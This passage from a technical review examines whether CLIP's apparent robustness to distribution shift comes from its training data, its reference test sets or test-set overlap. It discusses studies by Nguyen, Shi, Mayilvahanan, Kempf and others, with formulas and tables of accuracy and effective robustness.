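Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a model of linear classifiers similar to the Gaussian one described earlier, but with the training data included. Each dataset has a direction θ, which represents the pattern that separates its two classes, and a signal-to-noise ratio s. If θ belongs to the training data, θ₁ and s₁ to the standard test set, and θ₂ and s₂ to the shifted test set, the slope of the line on the probit scale is

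slope = s₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / (s₁ cos(θ₁, θ))

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and falls toward 0 as they become perpendicular. The formula leaves out the number of training images because that number affects both accuracies in the same proportion on this scale. Training on more images therefore moves a classifier along the same line unless the kind of image also changes, which gives it a new line.

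For example, suppose that the test sets are equally noisy and their directions are 40 degrees apart. Training data with the same direction as the standard test set gives a slope of 0.77. A second source, turned 15 degrees toward the shifted test set, gives 0.94. If both sources have the same strength, an equal mixture points halfway between them and gives 0.85. For a classifier with 76% standard accuracy, the predicted shifted accuracy is 70.6% with the first source, 74.6% with the second and 72.6% with the mixture. The mixture falls between the two sources, as in the experiments.

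The same simplified setting may also explain why filtering helps. LAION's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to compare each web image with its text and removed pairs that matched poorly. In that setting, filtering with a more robust model gives training data with a better slope, though no better than the filtering model's own. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully justify the real procedure, because they had not shown that CLIP has a better slope than a model trained on the unfiltered data.

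Averaging the outputs of two CLIP models, each trained on a different source, gives a combined model that falls on nearly the same line as a single model trained on both. A developer can therefore estimate the effect of adding a source without training a new model on the combined data.

These findings support training data as an explanation but weaken the claim about diversity. For a known shift, the most suitable single source was better than a more varied mixture. A mixture could still be safer when a developer does not know which shift to expect, since it avoids the worst result on each shift.

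### CLIP and DINO on the same images

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP with DINO, which learns from images alone. They trained both from scratch on the same 10 million web images, with the same type of vision transformer and the same number of passes through the data. They then trained a linear layer on top of each finished network to classify images.

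| Test set | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| CUB (bird species) | 52.3 | 43.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the two are about equally robust, in line with the 2022 study. Captions made a large difference only on tasks with very similar categories, such as car models and bird species.

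The comparison is weaker evidence about CLIP's robustness than it seems. Baek and colleagues' fitted line predicts 53.0% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for the CLIP model and 53.6% for DINO. Both predictions are close to the measured accuracies, so both models have an effective robustness (ρ) of about zero. This is probably because the final layer learned from ImageNet's labels, which removes most of CLIP's advantage. Captions gave no extra robustness in this setting, but the study can't explain a zero-shot gain that neither model had.

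Liu and colleagues also write that the scale of the training data governs robustness, but their results better fit the usual distinction between scale and effective robustness. With the same kind of linear layer, OpenAI's CLIP scores 79.5% on ImageNet and 68.9% on ImageNetV2. Its ImageNetV2 score is 15.9 points higher than the smaller CLIP model's, but its higher ImageNet accuracy predicts about 15.1 of those points.

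### Controlled mixtures of styles

A different experiment shows how varied training images help a model with a style it has never seen. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) started with ImageNet-Captions, which is almost entirely photographs. They added images from DomainNet, which has separate sets of clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. They kept the training sets about the same size and tested every model on the same 15 classes in one of these styles.

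In the table, the first column of results is for models trained only on photographs. The second is for models also trained on every style except the tested one. The third is for models trained on all the styles, including examples of the tested classes in the tested style.

| Tested style | Photographs only | Other styles added | Tested style included | Share of gap closed by other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
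| Clipart | 20.3 | 27.4 | 36.6 | 44% |
| Sketches | 19.5 | 30.1 | 44.3 | 43% |
| Infographics | 11.8 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 26% |
| Quickdraw | 0.8 | 4.8 | 51.5 | 8% |
| Paintings | 34.1 | 33.8 | 41.8 | None |

Images in other styles greatly improved recognition of clipart and sketches, but they barely helped with doodles and didn't help with paintings. The similarity between styles also matters, as clipart and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and doodles helped little or slightly reduced accuracy.

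Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes to the training data slightly reduced accuracy on the tested sketches, to 28.1%, when those classes were also possible answers in the test. Adding sketches of classes that were not possible answers raised it to 36.9%. Kempf and colleagues suggest that in the first case, the model learned a shortcut, which was to label a sketch as one of the classes it had already seen as sketches.

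As models got better at unfamiliar styles, they used more of the same internal features for a given object across styles. This overlap rose by 7.1 percentage points for clipart and 4.1 for sketches when other styles were added to the photographs. Doodles, the style with the worst transfer, shared fewer features and internal pathways with the other styles. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that varied images help when a network can reuse what it has learned about an object in another style.

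The study's results differ from those of Fang and colleagues on one point. Ordinary classifiers also became more robust as the mixture became more varied, but CLIP consistently did better. Kempf and colleagues suggest richer captions as a possible reason. This is plausible for the photographs, which had people's original text, but the captions for the DomainNet images were simple templates. About half of these templates named the style, which a class label does not do, so they could have helped the network separate an object from its style. The classifiers also used a different training procedure and a merged list of 895 classes. Captions may well add some robustness, but this comparison does not show how much. The larger and more consistent effect in both studies comes from the images.

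### Whether gains from diverse data count as robustness

Effective robustness measures results, and its definition does not exclude gains from training data. Taori and colleagues treated additional data as one way to raise it. A hospital or a car company choosing a model needs to know how accurate it will be under the expected conditions, and a model that learned from more varied images is useful whether or not its training method was new. People also recognize sketches after a lifetime of seeing drawings, and it would be strange to hold models to a stricter standard.

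Nguyen and colleagues add that "in-distribution" has no clear meaning for a model trained on a general web dataset. They therefore define a shift as a difference between two test sets, not between training and test data. By this definition, CLIP's gains clearly count as robustness.

One objection to calling these models robust is that the word usually means able to cope with the unfamiliar. A model that has seen thousands of sketches may be no better at this than an ImageNet classifier, and may just have fewer gaps in its training. OpenAI wrote that CLIP still generalizes poorly to images its training data did not cover, such as handwritten digits. Zero-shot CLIP recognizes 88% of them, while people recognize 99.75%. Another objection is that ImageNet is an unfair reference set, because the baseline models were trained on it and CLIP was not.

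For someone choosing a model, CLIP's advantage on sketches is real robustness to that shift, wherever it came from. But it would be misleading to take it as evidence that CLIP will handle a new kind of image equally well. Showing that requires a test on images known to be absent from the training data, like the one by Kempf and colleagues. In their experiment, training on other styles improved performance on sketches a little under half as much as training on sketches of the tested objects did, and it gave almost none of the possible improvement on doodles.

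## How the choice of in-distribution test set changes the score

A model's effective robustness, ρ, depends on which test set is used to measure its standard accuracy. For CLIP, researchers have nearly always used ImageNet, which is in-distribution for the baseline models but not for CLIP. If CLIP scores lower on ImageNet for that reason alone, the baseline predicts too low an accuracy for it under the shift, which makes ρ too high.

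### ImageNet models tested on CIFAR-10

In 2021, Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10, the reference set, and CIFAR-10.2, the shifted one. The classifiers had trained on neither, which is usually true of CLIP as well. CIFAR-10's classes have counterparts in ImageNet, so the team could enlarge CIFAR-10 images, give them to the classifiers and allow only answers from the matching classes. The classifiers formed a separate trend, closer to the diagonal than the line that CIFAR-10 models follow. Fine-tuning ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 moved them onto that line.

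Miller and colleagues suggest that training on CIFAR-10 biases a model toward patterns that work better on CIFAR-10's test images than on new ones. ImageNet classifiers don't have this bias, so their accuracy drops less. Their trend still lies below the diagonal, which suggests that CIFAR-10.2 is also somewhat harder for current models, although people do about equally well on both sets.

The team also tested two CLIP models, which fell slightly above the CIFAR-10 line but below the trend of the ImageNet classifiers. On this plot, ordinary ImageNet classifiers look more robust than CLIP.

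### The reversal between ImageNet and YFCC

Shi and colleagues showed that changing only the in-distribution test set can reverse a robustness comparison. They used ImageNetV2 to test 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, the Flickr collection that Fang and colleagues used. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the line for the YFCC models was above the line for the ImageNet models, except at very low accuracies. When they plotted it against accuracy on held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher.

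Both plots showed the same models with the same ImageNetV2 scores. Each group looked more robust when the reference images came from the other group's training source, because its accuracy on those images was low for its general ability. Both plots are correct, but the claim that "YFCC models are more robust than ImageNet models" is incomplete unless it names the reference set. The Whisper comparison has the same weakness, since only the competing model had trained on LibriSpeech.

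### A baseline with two reference test sets

Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both reference sets at once. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on the web test set, the baseline function becomes

β(x, y) = expit(wx·logit(x) + wy·logit(y) + b)

The weights wx and wy and the intercept b come from an ordinary least-squares fit on the logit scale. On that scale, this baseline is a plane rather than the straight line used with a single reference. Multi-ID effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the shifted test set minus the accuracy this baseline predicts.

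A little algebra shows how one plane can produce both of the contradictory plots. Suppose that among models with the same training data, the two reference accuracies follow a line of their own:

logit(y) = c·logit(x) + d

Web-trained models have a larger d, because they do better on web images at a given ImageNet accuracy. Assume for simplicity that c is the same for both groups. Substituting for y gives the trend against ImageNet accuracy, and substituting for x gives the trend against web accuracy:

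logit(β) = (wx + wy·c)·logit(x) + b + wy·d

logit(β) = (wx/c + wy)·logit(y) + b − wx·d/c

A larger d raises the line in the first equation and lowers it in the second. If both weights and c are positive, web-trained models will look more robust on one plot and less robust on the other, even when every model lies exactly on the plane.

The invented models below all lie on a plane with wx = 0.6, wy = 0.4 and b = −0.5, so each has a multi-ID ρ of zero.

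| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Web accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ImageNet | 60% | 45% | 41.7% |
| B | Web | 60% | 65% | 49.8% |
| C | ImageNet | 65% | 50% | 46.8% |
| D | Web | 45% | 50% | 35.0% |

Under the shift, the web-trained model leads by 8.1 points when the two models have the same ImageNet accuracy (A and B), but the ImageNet-trained model leads by 11.8 points when they have the same web accuracy (C and D).

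### Mixed training data and labels from captions

A good fit to two groups of models would not prove much. If each group follows a line and the lines are parallel, some plane always passes through both. The second reference accuracy might then only indicate which group a model belongs to.

Shi and colleagues added models trained on mixtures of ImageNet and web images, in proportions from 1:99 to an even split, to cover the range between the groups. To check the plane, they refitted it without these models and measured how far the models fell from it. For mixtures of ImageNet and LAION, leaving the models out of the fit raised their average error from 1.19 to 1.56 percentage points on ImageNet-R and from 1.47 to 2.91 on ObjectNet. The plane therefore also describes models it was not fitted to, though less well on ObjectNet.

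YFCC and LAION do not have class labels, so the team labeled images for the web test sets by matching class names to YFCC's tags and LAION's captions, much as Fang and colleagues had done for YFCC. For every class with at least 100 labeled images, they set aside 50 for testing and removed them from the training data. This produced 22,550 test images in 451 classes for YFCC and 20,400 in 408 classes for LAION.

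Nobody checked these labels by hand, and a caption can name an object that is barely visible or missing. The method may also favor CLIP models, which are trained to match images with captions like these. Some of their advantage on the web test sets could therefore come from training on captions rather than from training on similar images. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that human labels might be better but think the automatic ones give reasonable results.

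### Results with one and two reference sets

The table compares the usual baseline, which uses only ImageNet as a reference, to the two-reference baseline. The values of ρ are averages over the models trained only on web data.

| Web data | Shifted test set | R², one reference | R², two references | ρ, one reference | ρ, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | ImageNetV2 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 1.69 | −0.16 |
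| YFCC | ImageNet-R | 0.879 | 0.965 | 3.44 | 1.07 |
| YFCC | ImageNet-Sketch | 0.928 | 0.945 | 1.90 | 0.89 |
| YFCC | ObjectNet | 0.903 | 0.936 | 3.32 | 1.27 |
| LAION | ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| LAION | ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| LAION | ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| LAION | ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.24 | 1.77 |

Adding a predictor to a least-squares fit cannot lower its R², so the small increases are weak evidence. The increase from 0.216 to 0.982 for LAION on ImageNet-R is far too large to dismiss this way, and the average prediction error fell from 9.23 points to 1.32.

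Averaged over the four test sets, ρ fell from 5.96 to about zero for LAION models and from 2.59 to 0.77 for YFCC models. These values are not comparable with the CLIP results given earlier, because Shi and colleagues fitted even the single-reference baseline to all the models together. ImageNet models therefore average −5.05 in the LAION comparison rather than near zero. The gap from ImageNet models is easier to interpret, and it shrank from 11.0 points to almost nothing for LAION models and from 4.2 points to 0.7 for YFCC models.

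ObjectNet is the only test set on which both kinds of web-trained models keep an average ρ above one point. But the ImageNet models also have a positive average there, and the plane fits ObjectNet less well than the other sets, so this is not good evidence that the web-trained models still have an advantage.

The same method accounts for most of what Miller and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. When CIFAR-10 was the only in-distribution test set, 89 ImageNet models had an average ρ of 3.91 on CIFAR-10.2 and 2.77 on CINIC-10. Adding ImageNet accuracy reduced these averages to 0.56 and −0.52. A correction was clearly necessary for CINIC-10 because its shifted images come from ImageNet.

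### Models that keep some of their gain

Shi and colleagues also tested models that they had not used in the fit. They downloaded some, including OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and SLIP, which combines CLIP's training with learning from distorted copies of images. Others were their own CLIP models, fine-tuned on ImageNet either normally or with WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning.

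| Models | Web data | Average ρ, one reference | Average ρ, two references | Highest ρ on one test set, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 | 7.49 (ImageNet-R) |
| OpenCLIP | YFCC | 5.98 | 1.26 | 3.12 (ImageNet-R) |
| CLIP, from SLIP's creators | YFCC | 5.35 | −1.34 | 1.49 (ObjectNet) |
| SLIP | YFCC | 10.56 | 3.19 | 5.75 (ImageNet-R) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | LAION | −1.29 | 2.01 | 7.50 (ImageNet-Sketch) |
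| Ordinary fine-tuning | YFCC | −0.99 | −0.25 | 3.16 (ImageNet-Sketch) |
| WiSE-FT | LAION | 8.29 | 4.68 | 10.21 (ImageNet-Sketch) |
| WiSE-FT | YFCC | 3.30 | 1.63 | 4.41 (ImageNet-Sketch) |

The LAION version of OpenCLIP shows the largest change. Its ρ on ImageNet-R fell from 39.8 to 7.5, so using the second reference set removes about four fifths of its apparent robustness. On ImageNet-Sketch, its ρ fell from 38.9 to −1.3.

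The remaining 7.5 points are well beyond the plane's usual error on ImageNet-R, but they may not reflect robustness either. The OpenCLIP models are vision transformers trained on 400 million images, while the LAION models behind the baseline are ResNets trained on at most 15 million. The plane may not hold for models this different from the ones it was fitted to. The standard deviation across the OpenCLIP models is only 0.09 points, so they are probably near-copies and count as little more than one case.

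WiSE-FT and SLIP keep more of their gain on average, though not on every test set. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about either, because both methods may change what counts as the model's training distribution.

### Whether the second reference set removes too much

Controlling for a second accuracy is fair if it measures general ability on familiar images. It is less fair if that accuracy already includes the ability under test. Suppose that a share p of the web test set consists of drawings:

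web accuracy = (1 − p)·(accuracy on other images) + p·(accuracy on drawings)

A model that classifies drawings well then has higher web accuracy, which raises its predicted score on ImageNet-Sketch and lowers its ρ. Statisticians call this kind of mistake over-control. If p were 1, the baseline would predict accuracy on drawings from accuracy on drawings, and no model could show robustness to them.

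The objection is realistic for LAION. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted a deduplicated version of the collection. Renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified textures, made up at least 7.9% of the images under a strict threshold and 13.9% under the default one. In ImageNet's training set, the figures were 0.4% and 1.2%.

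If the LAION test set has the same composition as the collection, between 1,600 and 2,800 of its 20,400 images are renditions. A model with accuracy 30 percentage points higher than another's on these renditions would score 2.4 to 4.2 points higher on the LAION test set from this alone.

The two reference sets probably differ in more than drawings. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) built a separate test set, LAIONet, of 822,000 LAION images from 915 ImageNet classes, chosen by their captions. ImageNet classifiers scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet, while CLIP's accuracy on the two sets differed by only about 2 points. CLIP may have had an advantage, because LAION's creators had used it to filter the collection and Shirali and Hardt used it to compare captions with class definitions.

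Images within a LAIONet class also resemble one another less than those within an ImageNet class. Shirali and Hardt attribute this to how the images were selected. ImageNet's annotators saw each picture and could keep the typical ones, while choosing by caption preserves variety because a caption gives little detail about an object's exact appearance. In support of this, versions of ImageNetV2 with lower selection frequencies, meaning that fewer workers had picked their images, were more like LAIONet. A web reference set therefore also tests how well a model recognizes more varied images of each class, which is closer to the general ability that Shi and colleagues want to control for.

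Their case for two references starts from the reversal, which leaves no good reason to use ImageNet as the only reference when comparing ImageNet models with web-trained ones. They assume that ImageNet, YFCC and LAION are close to one another compared with a shifted set such as ImageNet-Sketch. The share of renditions in LAION weakens that assumption for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but it matters much less for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs. The ρ of LAION models still fell from 1.42 to −0.03 on ImageNetV2 and from 4.24 to 1.77 on ObjectNet, so the case for two references does not depend on drawings.

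The objection is therefore strongest where the reported gains were largest. A multi-ID ρ near zero on ImageNet-R means that LAION models do about as well on renditions as their accuracy on LAION images predicts. They are still clearly better at renditions than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. Using two references is better for testing whether CLIP's training method adds anything beyond its data, but the second reference removes much of the difference that matters when choosing a model to recognize sketches. Removing the renditions from the LAION test set and refitting the plane would show how much of the drop is due to over-control, and classifiers like those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues would make this feasible.

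### When two references are impractical

Shi and colleagues' method requires knowing what data each model was trained on. This excludes OpenAI's own CLIP models, which started the debate, because their training data are private. The method could in principle include a third dataset, but that would require another test set and many more trained models to fit a good baseline. For models with averaged weights, it is unclear what the training distribution is.

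The two-reference score also cannot replace the usual single-reference score when all models share the same training data. Among LAION models tested on ImageNetV2, the ranking based on LAION accuracy alone and the one based on both references had a Kendall coefficient of −0.49, so they disagreed on more pairs of models than they agreed on. Shi and colleagues recommend using both scores and suggest requiring a minimum quality of fit.

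### Keeping ImageNet as the only reference

*Interpreting CLIP* acknowledges that no model stands out when YFCC is added as a second reference, but uses only ImageNet because it shows clear differences between models. That choice is reasonable for studying how the internal features of models with high and low ρ differ. It would be a poor basis for calling the high-ρ models robust in general, because the reference set was chosen for the result it gives.

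A test built around CLIP's weaknesses can also make ImageNet models look better. Wang, Lin and colleagues collected animal photographs from iNaturalist and labeled their backgrounds for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). For each of 45 classes, they used a CLIP model to find an easy background and a hard one. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow, for example, but 70.9% of those on grass. When accuracy on the easy photographs was the in-distribution score and accuracy on the hard ones was the shifted score, ImageNet models had higher effective robustness than CLIP models.

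Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP models do not always generalize better than ImageNet models. Their result is good evidence that CLIP models share a reliance on backgrounds, because CLIP models that were not used to select the photographs also lost between 9 and 24 points. The comparison with ImageNet models is less fair, because the easy photographs are those on which one CLIP model did best. This inflates the standard accuracy of similar models and so raises the accuracy that the baseline predicts for them under shift. The model used for selection lost 30.2 points overall, while a model with the same architecture but OpenAI's training data lost 23.5.

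### One trend from the severity of mistakes

In *LCA-on-the-Line*, Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) keep ImageNet as the reference set but replace accuracy with a measure of how bad a model's mistakes are. Confusing an ostrich with a flamingo is a smaller mistake than confusing it with a lion. They expect a model that relies on long legs and a long neck to make the first mistake, and one that relies on grass in the background to make the second. A drawing of an ostrich still shows the legs and neck but may leave out the grass.

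The measurement uses WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. For a true class y and a wrong answer y′, let N be their lowest common ancestor (LCA), the most specific category that contains both. The distance is

D(y′, y) = I(y) − I(N), where I(node) = −log₂ p(node)

Here p(node) is the share of all classes under that node. With 1,000 equally weighted classes, the distance is the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes under N. It is 3 if N contains 8 classes and about 10 if N contains all 1,000. A model's score is the average distance over the images it misclassifies, so lower is better.

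In one comparison, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has an ImageNet accuracy of 73.3% and an LCA distance of 6.54. CLIP's ResNet-50 has a lower accuracy (57.9%) and a lower LCA distance (6.33). On ImageNet-R, CLIP scores higher than the ImageNet model, 56.2% to 36.1%, as its lower LCA distance predicts.

The table gives R² for predicting shifted accuracy from each measurement on ImageNet. The 75 models are 36 ImageNet classifiers and 39 models trained on images with text.

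| Shifted test set | Accuracy, all models | LCA distance, all models | Accuracy, ImageNet classifiers only | Accuracy, image–text models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.962 | 0.339 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.075 | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.860 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.020 | 0.779 | 0.801 | 0.851 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.009 | 0.704 | 0.523 | 0.578 |
| ObjectNet | 0.273 | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.945 |

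On four of the five sets, LCA distance restores a single trend for both kinds of model. It needs no second test set and no knowledge of the training data, so it can be applied to OpenAI's CLIP. *LCA-on-the-Line* criticizes the two-reference method for requiring several evaluation runs.

LCA distance also largely avoids the over-control objection about drawings, since ImageNet contains very few of them. The ImageNet-R result therefore shows that something that helps web-trained models with renditions is already visible in their mistakes on ordinary photographs.

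It is still unclear what that something is. Within either group, LCA distance predicts accuracy on ImageNet-R about as well as ordinary accuracy does (0.768 against 0.801 for ImageNet classifiers, and 0.867 against 0.851 for the others). Its advantage comes from bringing the two groups together, and any measurement that separates them in the right direction could partly achieve this. Zero-shot models also choose between class names, and related names may have similar text representations. This could partly explain why their mistakes are milder, whatever visual features they use.

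Accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 better than LCA distance does. *LCA-on-the-Line* suggests that ImageNetV2 resembles ImageNet so closely that even misleading patterns learned from ImageNet still work there, which raises the scores of ImageNet classifiers. Researchers therefore have to choose between the two measurements according to how different the shifted images look. Replacing the WordNet hierarchy with hierarchies built by grouping a model's image features lowered the average correlation with accuracy from 0.88 to 0.71 on ImageNet-R but raised it from 0.58 to 0.82 on ImageNetV2.

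## Whether the shifted test images are new to web-trained models

The choice of reference test set affects the horizontal axis of a robustness plot, and the choice of shifted test set similarly affects the vertical axis. ImageNet-Sketch is a shifted test set for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs. But its images came from Google Images, and most of ImageNet-R came from Flickr. If a model was trained on web images, its training data may include some of these pictures, or thousands like them.

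### What copies and similar images do to ρ

Training data can overlap with a test set by containing exact copies of test images, near-duplicates such as cropped versions, or other images of the same kind. If a test image is a sketch of an animal, for example, images of the same kind include other sketches of that animal and sketches of other things.

The effect of copies on effective robustness, ρ, depends on how many there are. Suppose that a share d of the shifted test images have copies in the training data. If the model's accuracy on those images is a₁, and would have been a₀ without the copies, then the copies raise ρ by

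d · (a₁ − a₀)

This can never exceed d. The same formula works for near-duplicates, but their number depends on how similar two images must be to count as near-duplicates. Copies of the standard test images have the opposite effect because they raise standard accuracy, which raises the shifted accuracy that the baseline predicts.

Other images of the same kind have no such limit, since they can help with every image in the test set. Learning from many sketches will probably also help a model on sketches outside the test set, which memorizing 1,000 test images would not do.

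In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) counted the test images that have a copy or near-duplicate in two training sets. They treated two images as a match if their numerical representations in a CLIP model were almost identical.

| Test set | Images | With a match in ImageNet's training set | With a match in LAION-400M |
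|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 10 | 24 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

LAION-400M has matches for about 3.1% of the sketches. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the matched sketches, but only 35% of the sketches without a similar training image. With these figures, the formula gives an increase in ρ of about one point. Even if the model would have misclassified every matched sketch without the copies, the increase would be at most 3.1 points, and CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-Sketch is about ten times that.

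ImageNet's own training set also overlaps with 2.7% of its test images, which could add up to 0.7 points to the standard accuracy of a classifier that scores 76%. The overlap makes web-trained models look very slightly more robust than they are, because it shifts the baseline but not their own scores.

### Retraining CLIP without the closest matches

The difference between 35% and 69% does not prove that similar training images caused the higher accuracy, because a typical drawing of a common object probably has close matches on the web and is easy to recognize anyway. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore retrained CLIP without the closest matches.

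They started with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without most of its internal duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image t, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set. They then removed every LAION image x that was more similar to t than that one:

remove x if s(x, t) > max s(z, t), taken over all ImageNet training images z

Here s is the cosine similarity of two images' representations. After this step, a test sketch's closest remaining match was no closer than its closest match in ImageNet's training set. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained models, which are all CLIP models with a ViT-B/32 image network.

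| Test set used for pruning | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| All six in the study | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

An ImageNet classifier with 68% standard accuracy would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Pruning therefore lowered CLIP's ρ by roughly 15%, from about 36 points to about 31. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that close matches are not the main reason for CLIP's performance, and that CLIP must learn more general features from its large and varied training data.

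The experiment is strong evidence against copying as the main explanation. Some close matches may have escaped removal, because the researchers used a CLIP model to find them. A larger CLIP model gave similar results (correlations of 0.80 to 0.93), but both models could miss the same matches.

The more serious limitation is that the rule equalizes only the closest match. After pruning, LAION still had 8.9 million images within 10% of the similarity limit for some test sketch, while ImageNet had 131,000. The retrained CLIP model had therefore seen far more images that were almost as close as the closest match than an ImageNet classifier had.

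### Training on photographs alone

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed whole kinds of image instead of close matches. They used their classifiers to split LAION-200M into LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. They set the threshold so that about 98% of the images in each group belonged there, and left out nearly two thirds of the collection as ambiguous.

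They then trained CLIP models on four datasets of 57 million images each. Some test sets mix photographs and renditions, so they also cleaned the test sets with the same classifiers. In a hand-labeled sample of 1,000 ImageNet-R images, for example, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous. The table shows average accuracy on five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training data | Photographs | Renditions | Photographs, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
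|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on the cleaned renditions, while its accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Putting renditions back restored the lost accuracy. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so adding more photographs alone seems unlikely to make up for the loss.

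Effective robustness followed the same pattern. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, LAION models trained only on photographs had a much lower ρ than other LAION models and were closer to the ImageNet baseline. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, their ρ was about the same as for models trained on ordinary LAION data.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalization to unfamiliar data. This is fair for most of CLIP's advantage on renditions, but too strong in general. The models trained on photographs kept their effective robustness on the photographic shifts, so renditions in the training data cannot explain that robustness. Training on more photographs also helped somewhat with renditions, since it reduced the number of renditions a model needed to reach a given accuracy.

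The experiment does not fully isolate style. The researchers did not balance the objects shown in LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition, and they expect the objects to differ between the two. The ambiguous images probably affect accuracy too. The researchers estimate that the random sample contains only 4.5 to 7.9 million renditions, yet training on it gave about the same accuracy on renditions as training on the mixture with 13 million. Images that are partly drawn, such as collages, may make up for the smaller number of renditions.

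### Why both results can be true

The two studies' measurements do not conflict, although the later study is presented as a direct challenge to the pruning study. Pruning against ImageNet-R removed only 2.4 million of the 15.7 million clear renditions in LAION-200M. Even after pruning against all six test sets, renditions made up at least 6.4% of the dataset, compared with 7.9% before. The training data for a model trained on this pruned dataset therefore contained no close matches for the test sketches but still included more than ten million other renditions.

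Much of CLIP's accuracy on sketches is therefore explained by other renditions in its training data, and little by close matches to the test images. The later results rule out the stronger reading of the pruning study, that CLIP would do nearly as well if sketches were truly new to it. The study did not claim to have tested this. It noted that drawings of other objects remained in the training data, and it asked whether CLIP could combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognize sketches of dogs.

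Kempf and colleagues tested this kind of combination in experiments with controlled mixtures of styles. Adding sketches of unrelated objects to the photographs raised accuracy on the test sketches from 19.5% to 27.1%. Adding other styles as well closed 70% of the gap to a model trained on sketches of the tested objects. They suggest the same ability could explain why CLIP performed so well after pruning.

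Such combinations do not always work. In the same study, a model trained on doodles of some objects recognized 50.7% of new doodles of those objects but only 1.7% of doodles of other objects, even though its training data showed the other objects in several other styles. Memorization thus does not fully explain CLIP's success with sketches, but that success seems to require training on some drawings, and even that may not be enough.

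### Test photographs chosen by CLIP's mistakes

Researchers designed most of the usual shifted test sets with ImageNet classifiers in mind. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Wang and colleagues instead used a CLIP model to build CounterAnimal, the test set described earlier that includes polar bears on snow and on grass. They kept only animals for which the model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. The set contains 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

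They also checked whether the hard backgrounds are rare in web data by counting backgrounds among the 100 closest matches for each animal in LAION-5B, a larger LAION collection. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 listed animals. For example, 30 pictures showed ostriches on the ground and none showed them in water. This supports the idea that CLIP has trouble with scenes that are rare in its training data, although many of the counts are small.

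CounterAnimal makes ImageNet models look more robust than CLIP, but the ranking depends on which model selected the photographs. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues repeated the selection with an ImageNet model. The table compares pairs of CLIP and ImageNet models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs in the original test set.

| Model | Easy, chosen by CLIP | Hard, chosen by CLIP | Easy, chosen by ImageNet model | Hard, chosen by ImageNet model |
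|---|---|---|---|---|
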